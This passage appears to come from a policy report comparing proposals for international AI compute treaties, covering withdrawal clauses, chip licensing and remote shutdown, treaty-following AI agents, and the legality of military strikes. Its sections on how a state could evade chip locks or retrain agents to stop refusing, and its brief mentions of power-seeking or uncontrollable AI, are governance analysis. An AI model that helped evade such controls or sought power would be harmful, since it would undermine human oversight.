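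A state that leaves no longer has to admit inspectors or accept amendments that it had no part in making. It also regains the ability to condemn a strike as illegal. Parties agree not to regard a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a treaty cannot impose that view on a non-party.

Article XV of the MIRI agreement lets a state leave the coalition but keeps it subject to the ban. The state would have to give up its chips just when it believed its supreme interests were in danger. It also would not gain the usual freedom to build what the treaty restricted, which the United States used soon after leaving the ABM Treaty. These terms are consistent with MIRI's view of the danger, because an exit that let a country build a superintelligence would defeat the agreement's purpose.

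The severity of these terms gives a state reason to ignore them. Suppose Berin's chips are worth 20 to it in permitted uses, and political changes have made membership so costly that it is determined to go. If it follows Article XV, it loses 20. It could instead announce its exit and keep the chips. Suppose it then gains 10 if the others do nothing and loses 50 if they respond with force or severe sanctions. With *r* as the chance that they respond, defiance is worth

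10 × (1 − *r*) − 50*r* = 10 − 60*r*.

When *r* is below 0.5, this is better than losing 20, so Berin will hand over its chips only if it thinks the others are more likely than not to act.

A departing great power would be in an even stronger position, because nothing in the draft suspends its seat on the Council during the notice period. The United States or China could veto the arrangements for removing its own chips, as well as any finding that it was obstructing them, and its departure would then leave the Council with one member.

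Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite North Korea's exit from the NPT. They mention stronger methods, such as building shutdown switches into chips or placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner withdrew. The draft lists remote shutdown as a possible way to monitor chips but does not require it. A withdrawing power would have to surrender its chips voluntarily or under threat of force.

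### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke's agreement is looser and has a planned end. He assumes a compute limit that NATO's members and China have signed, and he concentrates on when the parties should raise or abolish it. He judges seven kinds of condition by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

1. *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper.
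2. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom governments keep to act on their own changing views.
3. *Verifiability* is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
4. *Precedent* is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The order is based on the assumption that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they were less worried, Finke expects they would give more weight to the last three. His ratings are as follows.

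| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
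| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions agreed later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Finke does not turn these ratings into scores. A rough calculation could count high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and weight the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order. Progress in preparedness, which means safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, then comes first with 23 points, and individual withdrawal comes last with 17. Finke still includes individual withdrawal as a safeguard against outsiders.

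Nobody can yet specify how much preparedness would be enough, so Finke would defer that decision. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties had not agreed on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He takes the idea from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before agreeing on any cuts. Because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did, he would impose the limit first.

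Finke recognises that under a fixed term, companies that expect the agreement to lapse can spend five years preparing to resume. A fixed term also provides a second exit, as it did in New START, because a government that wants to be free of the agreement can reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. To make this harder, Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of parties could be enough to move to the next phase.

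Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months to match the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Developers of the largest facilities, which draw a gigawatt, plan to take at least twelve months. A party that gave notice on the day an outsider began a four-month build would be free of the treaty when the data centre was ready. If the party noticed the construction two months late, the outsider could train for two months before the party could respond. Finke assumes that members can neither prevent nor predict an outsider's growth in computing power. Reliable monitoring would weaken the case for such a short notice period.

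The twelve-month wait before withdrawal in MIRI's draft and the four-month wait in Finke's serve opposite purposes. Finke wants a threatened party to be able to resume development and stay ahead, so a long wait would defeat the purpose of leaving. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, want time to remove the leaving state's chips so that it cannot resume. The choice depends on whether a lead in AI would protect anyone. If nobody can control a superintelligence, Finke's clause would let a second country join a race that ends badly whoever wins. If governments think they could control one, they will want his clause and probably reject MIRI's.

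Finke supports leaving out the withdrawal clause when there is no such outsider by citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The naval treaty only weakly supports having no exit, since it allowed members to leave after about fourteen years and Japan did. It is better evidence for a long minimum term. Finke's main reason for letting members leave would also disappear if they could reliably deny chips to non-parties, because the outsider he worries about would not exist.

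### How other proposals compare

Miotti and Wasil published an earlier draft in 2023, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It would ban training above a set amount of computation, require countries to prepare and test emergency plans, and commit them to negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. Scholefield, Martin and Barten, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), prefer a conditional treaty under which developers could exceed a compute threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk became unacceptable.

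The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of campaigners and non-governmental organisations, is more concerned with how states would write the treaty. It wants them to convene an assembly like the one that drafted the US Constitution, so that no single country could veto the result. Lawyers outside the AI safety field have also called for international rules. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, and Walton (2026) argue that, given technology executives' own warnings, international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed.

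| Proposal | Rule on AI development | Who oversees it | Main weakness in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP | The United States and China, by consensus | Either can block action against itself |
| Finke | A compute limit for five years | The parties, advised by a new organisation | A government can wait for the term to end |
| Miotti and Wasil | No training above a compute cap | An agency still to be negotiated | No common enforcer until negotiations succeed |
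| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Audits above a threshold, with a possible pause | A network of AI safety institutes | Institutes depend on their own governments |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | International control of the most dangerous AI | A body that the assembly would design | A great power that expects to lose votes can stay out |

The last two proposals avoid a veto in different ways, but each leaves a great power another way to resist. The American framers could start their union with nine states and wait for the rest, but an AI treaty without the United States or China would leave a leading developer free to continue. The conditional treaty is easier to join because companies can keep developing AI as long as they pass the audits. It would become much more burdensome if the institutes ordered a pause, which would give a government that joined when compliance was easy its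 strongest reason to leave.

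## Enforcement built into AI chips and AI agents

A state that leaves the MIRI agreement might refuse to give up its chips. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention three optional arrangements that would depend less on that state's cooperation. Each side could hold a switch that shuts off the other's chips, each chip could need continued approval from several governments to operate, or countries could place their chips in third countries.

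### A switch for each side

The United States and China could agree to install switches in each other's large clusters, so that either government could permanently disable the other's chips. If China left the agreement and kept its clusters, the United States would disable them by sending a signal, without needing a Council vote or an air strike.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips in an unknown location if their owner has shielded them and disconnected them from the internet. A state that planned to leave an agreement could disconnect its chips shortly beforehand.

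The arrangement also favours whoever acts first. Suppose Arda and Berin each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's AI chips. Berin could isolate its own clusters from Arda's switch, disable Arda's chips, and only then announce that it is leaving the treaty. Both governments can foresee this, so each has a reason to use its switch early in a crisis, even if it would rather keep the treaty. Because the damage is permanent, a false alarm or a stolen code could do as much harm as a deliberate attack.

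### Licences that run out

In Petrie's design, chips stop working unless they keep receiving permission. The manufacturer would scatter thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, across each chip. Each block would control a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Permission works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero.
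2. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that grants permission.
3. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops the circuit it controls.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Cutting the cables would not help, because the chips would then receive no new licences.

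Several governments could each hold a key, and a chip would need signatures from a set number of them to run. If one of them left the treaty, the others would stop signing for its chips. If every government had to sign, any one of them could impose this penalty by refusing, much as a single veto could bring back the sanctions on Iran.

The number of signatures required determines who can abuse this power. If *n* governments hold keys and a chip needs *k* signatures, the chip stops only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 governments refuse to sign. If there are five governments and all must sign, any one of them can stop anyone's chips and could demand a trade concession in return for signing. If only three must sign, it takes three refusals to stop a chip, but a state that leaves the agreement could keep licensing its own chips with the help of two allies. In Petrie's design, the list of accepted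 keys is part of the circuit, so the other governments could not simply remove the key of a state that had left.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also considers letting any one major state issue a valid licence, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips could be shut down. This protects against abuse, but it would be useless against a departing great power that held a key, because that state could sign its own licences. If the United States and China are the only signers, either each can stop the other's chips or neither can.

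### What a leaving state can do in 30 days

Suppose that each licence lasts 30 days and that all of Berin's licences renew on the same day. Berin can choose when to leave, so it will leave just after a renewal and keep computing for the full 30 days. The other governments could stagger the renewal dates, so that about a thirtieth of Berin's chips stopped each day after it left. Berin would then get about half as much computing, whichever day it chose.

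The table shows how many operations Berin could complete if all its licences ran out together. The chip speed is the same as in the earlier examples.

| Time left on the licences | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

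With 100,000 chips, 30 days is just long enough to reach 10^26 FLOP, the illustrative danger level used earlier. Two spare licences per chip would extend that to 90 days. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), which describes Petrie's earlier design, would ideally let a chip store several licences so that a late renewal did not interrupt its work. In the newer design, a chip loses its allowance when the power goes off, so Berin could not unplug licensed chips and restart them at a hidden site. But the allowance counts operations, not days, so Berin could leave its chips powered but idle and save the allowance for later. A true 30-day limit would also need a clock on the chip.

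Licences change Berin's choice because it can no longer keep working chips by refusing to surrender them. In the earlier example, surrender cost Berin 20, and it did better by defying the treaty if the chance of a severe response, *r*, was below 0.5. Now let *x* be the value of one last month of unrestricted computing. Defiance is worth *x* − 20 if the others do nothing beyond withholding licences, and −50 if they respond with force or severe sanctions. It is better than surrender only if

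*r* < *x*/(*x* + 30).

If the month is worth 2 to Berin, the threshold falls from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent, so Berin will probably hand over the chips. If the month is long enough to complete a decisive training run, *x* might be 60, which raises the threshold to 67 per cent. Berin will then defy the treaty even if it thinks a severe response is more likely than not.

The licence period therefore has to be well below the breakout time. But if licences are very short, a broken connection could stop chips that nobody meant to stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

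Drafters would also have to decide whether the other governments must keep signing a departing state's chip licences during the notice period. If they must, a state leaving under MIRI's terms could use its chips under inspection for twelve months, plus any time left on its last licence. If they can stop at once, the state loses a year of permitted computing by leaving lawfully.

### Chips in third countries

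A state could also keep its most important chips in another country and use them over a network. It would still own the chips, but the host would control the building they are in. If the owner left the treaty, the host could confiscate or destroy them. India and North Korea were able to keep foreign nuclear equipment because it was on their territory. Placing chips abroad would give that physical control to the enforcers, and it would require no new technology.

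Before leaving the agreement, however, a state could copy its trained models to computers at home, where the host could not seize them. It could also bribe, threaten or invade the host. A country that both the United States and China trusted might be too weak to resist either. The host could itself abuse its position by demanding more money or seizing the chips in an unrelated quarrel.

An institution that all the major powers would trust with such authority may not exist, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how hard it is to find or create one. The paper proposes using the chip as the trusted third party. A separate processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, check its work and enforce agreed rules, such as a compute threshold. If someone broke into the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip.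 Governments could change the rules only by signing an update together, so none of them could suddenly free its chips from the rules by leaving the agreement.

### Whether the technology is ready

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses twenty ways of using hardware to enforce rules on AI. He rates off-switches and sealed processors as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. He rates control by several governments lower, as speculative, partly because nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what happens when a signer does not respond. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose own plan includes licences, also concede that the mechanisms requiring new hardware are not ready for use.

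Some of the technology needed to build enforcement into chips already exists. Intel sells a product that unlocks processor features under licence, and Nvidia's H100 can prove which software it is running. But researchers have repeatedly found ways around Intel's secure processing areas, and as of Ansari's review, Nvidia's equivalent did not work across the large groups of chips that train frontier models.

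Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that measures and limits computation, and that the hardware would take another four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more optimistic about one type of sealed processor. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

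Nobody has shown that such chips could withstand a government with unlimited physical access to them. Petrie designs mainly against a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend, and treats a state openly trying to unlock its chips as a more ambitious case. A state that leaves a treaty falls into the second category. Ansari argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. This would help catch a state cheating in secret, but it would not deter one that has announced its exit and expelled the inspectors.

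Existing chips also lack these locks. Petrie cites an estimate that the world's stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had a lock, the older chips would provide only about 4 per cent of the total after four years. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of uncontrolled chips, not their share of the total. The older chips would still need inspectors and guards.

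A country that makes its own chips can escape more slowly by producing them without locks. A state that left and made 20,000 unlocked chips a month would have 100,000 after five months and could reach 10^26 FLOP about a month later. Aarne and Petrie think this delay would give other governments a chance to react. They also note that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips when they wrote in 2025, and they suggest deliberately spreading production across countries so that none could leave this way. China, however, has good reason to want a complete supply chain of its own. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may spread to more countries in about the time it would take to develop and introduce the locks.

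### A rival's hand on the switch

One objection to remote shutdown is that no great power will let a rival decide whether its computers run. This would apply even if the technology worked perfectly, and Ansari considers it a bigger obstacle than the engineering. If a country's banks, hospitals and armed forces depended on AI, a rival could do as much damage by refusing to renew the AI's licences as by attacking, and could threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or territory. Governments would also fear hidden flaws in the chips. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

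Supporters can reply that Arda would hesitate to stop Berin's chips over a tariff because Berin could stop Arda's in return. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to use this power mainly as leverage. A state that was falling behind could press the leading state to slow down or share its technology.

Careful design and inspection could reduce the fear of hidden flaws. A chip could contain two processors, each built by a rival bloc to the same specification, and lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

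Mutual exposure may still be unequal. A state that relies more heavily on AI has more to lose from a shutdown, while one with its own chip factories can recover sooner. Governments might agree more readily if the treaty exempted military chips, but they would then suspect each other of hiding training runs at military sites. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the veto only to chips for AI research and letting other chips keep running approved models. They think it would be hard to separate these uses with early versions of the technology.

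A secret way around the locks would be more dangerous. If Berin could unlock its own chips, it could refuse to license Arda's and become the only one still computing. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to show how this affects an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth *V*, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Let *h* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *f* the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by breaking it if

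*V* × (1 − *h*) × *f* < 1.

With *V* = 1.5 and *h* = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *f* is below 0.74. If *V* rises to 2, the limit drops to 0.56.

When an agreement relies on inspection alone, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects a violation, so *f* should stay close to 0.5. When it relies on locks, the other side may need months to free its own chips. If that raises *f* to 0.9, breaking the agreement is worth more than keeping it, at about 1.2. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on inspection would probably be more stable. Locks would have an advantage if a violation lasting only hours could be decisive, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in 2025.

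The model leaves out withdrawal. Locks have a clearer benefit there, because a state that leaves openly loses its working chips. But the threat of mutual shutdown deters a government only while it believes both sides' locks work.

### AI agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes restricting what AI systems do instead of whether their chips run. States would build AI agents, which are systems that can carry out complex tasks without detailed instructions. These agents would follow their government's orders unless an order would breach a chosen treaty. If Berin's officials told such an agent to plan an undeclared data centre, it would refuse. As governments hand more of their work to agents, they could promise to obey a treaty without letting rivals monitor every instruction. The proposal covers agents that states use and leaves private companies' agents for later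 work.

For AI agents to enforce a treaty, someone has to decide what it means. The agents could apply the Vienna Convention's general rules, which give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, but governments can still disagree under those rules. They disagreed about who counted as a "participant" in the Iran nuclear deal, and agents trained in Washington and Moscow might have learned opposite answers.

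The treaty could instead set its own rules of interpretation and appoint a court or arbitrators. The parties would then have to agree on who would hear cases, whether anyone could veto the rulings, and what agents should do while a case is pending. If agents stopped work whenever someone raised a doubt, a rival could disrupt them by inventing disputes. If they carried on, a ruling might come too late to prevent a breach.

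The agents also might not refuse reliably. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a few years of serious research could probably make the systems of that time refuse to violate international agreements. They expected this might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems, because it resembles the general problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Supporters of the strictest treaties therefore could not rely on such agents to control a superintelligence.

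Other governments would also need proof that a state was using the same agent they had tested. Secure hardware could check this by comparing the models' weights, the numbers that make up each model. However, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips would be safe from tampering by a powerful state.

A state that has left the treaty could probably retrain its agents, since it would have the weights and the treaty would no longer forbid the change. Training a model to stop refusing certain requests usually takes far less computation than building it. The state could also switch to other agents or give the work to people. Drafters could ban retraining until the notice period ended, but a government determined to leave could ignore the ban.

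Chip licences could make retrained agents harder to use. Petrie suggests that future licences might allow a chip to run only particular models. Berin could then retrain its agents on unlocked chips but could not run the retrained agents on its licensed chips. Once the others stopped renewing its licences, the licensed chips would not run the old agents either.

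## Force against violators and states that have left

A government that has expelled the inspectors and unlocked its chips has little more to fear from fines, lost votes or a cut in supplies. Scher and colleagues fall back on force in that case. Article XII of their draft lets any party sabotage or bomb a project that aims at superintelligence, and Article XV keeps that threat in place against states that have left the agreement.

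### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs" until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

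Governments have never agreed on whether a state may use force before it is attacked. Those who believe it can usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later insisted that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. Some states accept self-defence against an attack that is imminent in this sense. Force against a remote or uncertain danger has never been widely accepted, as the lawyer Jyoti Singh explains in the Hindustan Times article *Lowering the threshold for the legal ‘use of force’*.

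The American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 revived the dispute. Officials called it pre-emptive but published no detailed evidence that an Iranian attack was imminent, according to Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026). Chris Gevers, a law professor it quotes, objects that dangerous capabilities are not enough to justify force, because states could then decide for themselves when the Charter restrains them. Some states already decide this for themselves. The Carnegie Endowment introduced an interview that March by saying that President Trump had "decapitated a country without real legal justification" twice in two months.

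Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Supporters of a strike could argue that an attack should count as "imminent" when a state has its last chance to stop it, as some lawyers already hold for cyberattacks. If nobody could stop a superintelligence after its release, that chance would come during training. But self-defence is a response to an attack, and a government that lost control of its own AI would have caused an accident. A state also cannot justify force just by saying its survival is threatened. The International Court of Justice recognised a right to survival in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but Singh points out that it kept that right within the ordinary limits of self-defence. The judges also said they could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, which leaves a little room for the survival argument.

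A Security Council resolution would avoid these problems. In 1990 the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and a similar resolution on AI could apply to states that had never joined the treaty. A resolution authorising a strike on a third country would be more likely to pass than usual if the United States and China led the coalition, because only Britain, France or Russia might then veto it. The Council could not authorise force against the United States or China, because either could veto the resolution.

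### Article XII, clause by clause

Under the draft, a party may act when it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to build or deploy a superintelligence, or is about to try, in violation of the treaty's main articles. The party judges the evidence itself. Because the draft treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, a training run one-third the size of DeepSeek-V3's could qualify. The clause also covers non-parties.

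Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Parties should first try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but they can skip these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". This exception would cover many of the most important cases, because a violator with a large cluster might need only a month, and sanctions rarely change a government's mind that quickly.

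The permitted measures include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on hardware. Parties must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war would still apply and are stricter, since they forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

It is hard to strike a data centre without harming civilians, because a building where someone is training a forbidden AI model may also store a hospital's records. On 1 March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare* reports that the next morning people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for a taxi or check their bank balance.

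The draft forbids parties from using a Protective Action as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a regime or extracting resources. At the start, or as soon as security permits, the acting party must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and what the party under attack can do to end it. This requirement fits poorly with covert sabotage, which works best when the victim mistakes it for an ordinary fault.

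The action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the acting party decides that the threat has passed. The other parties promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation or respond with reprisals or sanctions. They don't have to attack anyone themselves. According to MIRI's summary, Article I does not oblige parties to enforce the ban on outsiders, only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" for doing so. A party's neighbours could still read that as a duty to open their airspace.

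Afterwards the Executive Council reviews the action and can penalise a party if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. But the United States and China can each veto a finding against their own strike. The September 2025 version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XII*, also required the Council to report its review to a conference of all the parties, but the November draft has no such conference. An objecting government can still raise misuse of Article XII as a dispute, but that procedure returns the matter to the same Council.

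### Whether a state can agree in advance to an attack

A government can lawfully invite foreign forces to fight on its territory, as Iraq did in 2014 when it asked for help against Islamic State. Article XII is more unusual because it requires a government to consent years ahead to a strike that it would oppose when the time came.

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' duties under the Charter prevail over their duties under any other treaty. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. Lawyers generally count the ban on aggression as one. Defenders of the clause can reply that force used with a state's consent is not force *against* that state, so there is no conflict. This is convincing while the government still consents. But if Berin signs the treaty and its next president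 objects to an imminent attack, lawyers disagree about whether the signature still counts as consent.

Cyprus shows how such a clause can go wrong. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone if they could not act together, but only to restore the island's constitutional order. In 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, Turkey invaded, citing the treaty. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops still occupy the north more than fifty years later.

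The African Union's members gave narrower consent. Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act, in force since 2001, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, so no member can act on its own judgment and the accused state has no veto. Lawyers still dispute whether the Union would also need the Security Council's authorisation.

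The Union has never used this power. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where the government was violently suppressing its opponents, and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if Burundi refused to admit the troops. Burundi's president said his people would fight them. The next month the Assembly decided not to send the force without his agreement. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, a single party could have acted alone. Requiring a two-thirds vote would be a better safeguard against abuse, but the Burundi case suggests that it might lead to no action.

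Consent cannot justify an attack on Dalen, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it. The parties can promise not to punish one another for bombing Dalen, but they cannot waive Dalen's rights. With or without the treaty, they would need a Security Council resolution or a valid claim of self-defence to attack lawfully.

Force is harder to justify against a former party. The Vienna Convention frees a departing state from further duties unless the treaty provides otherwise, which Article XV does. The state could answer that no one can irrevocably consent to an attack. Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT, as a precedent for Protective Actions against former parties. The resolution is a weak precedent for military strikes because it did not authorise force, and the Security Council was using powers that North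 Korea had accepted as a UN member.

If Anyone Builds It states in its notes to the September version that its drafters are not well versed in international law and that the text is offered as an illustration. In October 2026, Future of Citizenship asked in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* how international law treats the use of force to stop rogue AI.

### What strikes on weapons programmes have achieved

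On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Iraq never ran the reactor. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option without a firm plan, and that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a determined secret programme. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, and foreign intelligence agencies missed much of the work. Inspectors uncovered and dismantled the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

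Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor had a better result, since Syria is not known to have tried to build another. Scher and colleagues also mention Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. By outside estimates, the worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox, after its government had obstructed UN weapons inspectors. Some American officials who searched Iraq after 2003 thought the bombing had discouraged what remained of its weapons work. But the bombing also deprived the outside world of its best source of information, because the inspectors left just before it began and did not return until November 2002. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons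 stockpiles that their own investigators later found Iraq had destroyed years earlier.

The damage to Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 is still disputed. President Trump said American bombs had "obliterated" the main enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several facilities. The Pentagon later estimated the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

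These estimates partly measure different things. A country can lose its large plants for years and still run a few centrifuges at a hidden site, especially if it has kept its enriched uranium. The second campaign did not settle the matter either. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April 2026, but in May Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the job was unfinished because Iran had not handed over its uranium or dismantled its enrichment plants, X-Risk Daily reports.

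A strike might delay an AI project for longer than it would delay Iran's nuclear programme. Iran can make its own centrifuges, but a non-party cut off from the chip supply could not easily replace 100,000 advanced processors. Data centres are also easy to find because they are large and use a great deal of power, and their transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*.

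But a strike would have to come before the training run ended, just as Israel hit Osirak before the reactor held any nuclear fuel. Once the run was over, the owner could copy the finished model to another site, and bombing the data centre would no longer remove it. The engineers would also keep what they had learned. And if the target shut out inspectors, as Iran did, its next data centre would be harder to find.

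### Deterrence without a treaty

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the great powers already deter one another from racing to build superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their account, a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it fears that the rival might win and dominate everyone, or might lose control of the AI. Each state expects such sabotage and so has less reason to race.

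The sabotage could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and end with strikes on data centres. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to announce these steps in advance, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance. Like a self-enforcing agreement, MAIM needs no council and no consent. But Article 2(4) would still apply, and a preventive strike would be as legally doubtful as one under Article XII.

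Sabotage has to happen before an AI project succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation can deter even if it comes after the attack, because the attacker still suffers. A rival must therefore notice the project, recognise that it has become dangerous and still be able to stop it. Each of these is uncertain, because AI improves gradually and there is no equivalent of a nuclear test to show when the danger begins.

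*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who has not heard of it. The paper adds that better chips and algorithms would probably make MAIM temporary. A standoff lasting years could also make AI more dangerous, because each government would want systems that policed its rivals and strongly favoured its own side, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power. The paper argues that racing would raise the risk of escalation too, so it does not present a race as the safer choice.

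Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied to some of the critics. They argue that rivals don't need a perfect view of each other's AI work, because AI companies are poorly protected against spies, and that governments could set the limit at AI systems that carry out AI research without people. They also think deterrence looks better when compared with the alternatives. The first point is persuasive as long as frontier training needs enormous data centres, but it would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough for a hidden cluster to do the same work.

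Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a penalty for a violator who succeeds. States would publicly agree that anyone who gained an advantage by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence with roughly human values would then know how to remedy the violation that created it. This could deter a government that hopes its AI will protect it from punishment. The penalty would not address the danger that Article XII is meant to prevent, which is an AI that nobody can control.

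### Whether to state the threat openly

Other treaties usually don't state the possibility of force. Scher and colleagues include it because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. A written clause can also set limits that an unstated threat would lack, such as the ban on regime change. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* defends the idea because lawful force is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so a government that knows exactly what will bring an attack can avoid it.

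The clause is only as predictable as the judgment of the party that uses it. Suppose intelligence agencies suspect 1,000 sites, of which 50 house forbidden projects, and their methods flag 90 per cent of the real projects and 10 per cent of the innocent sites. They would flag 45 real projects and 95 innocent sites, so "credible evidence" of this quality would be wrong about two times out of three.

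A government might strike anyway. Let *b* be the chance that the suspicion is correct, *s* the chance that a strike stops a real project, *D* the harm the project would otherwise do, *e* the chance that the strike starts a wider war, and *W* the harm of that war. Leaving aside the damage from the strike itself, attacking looks worthwhile if

*b* × *s* × *D* > *e* × *W*.

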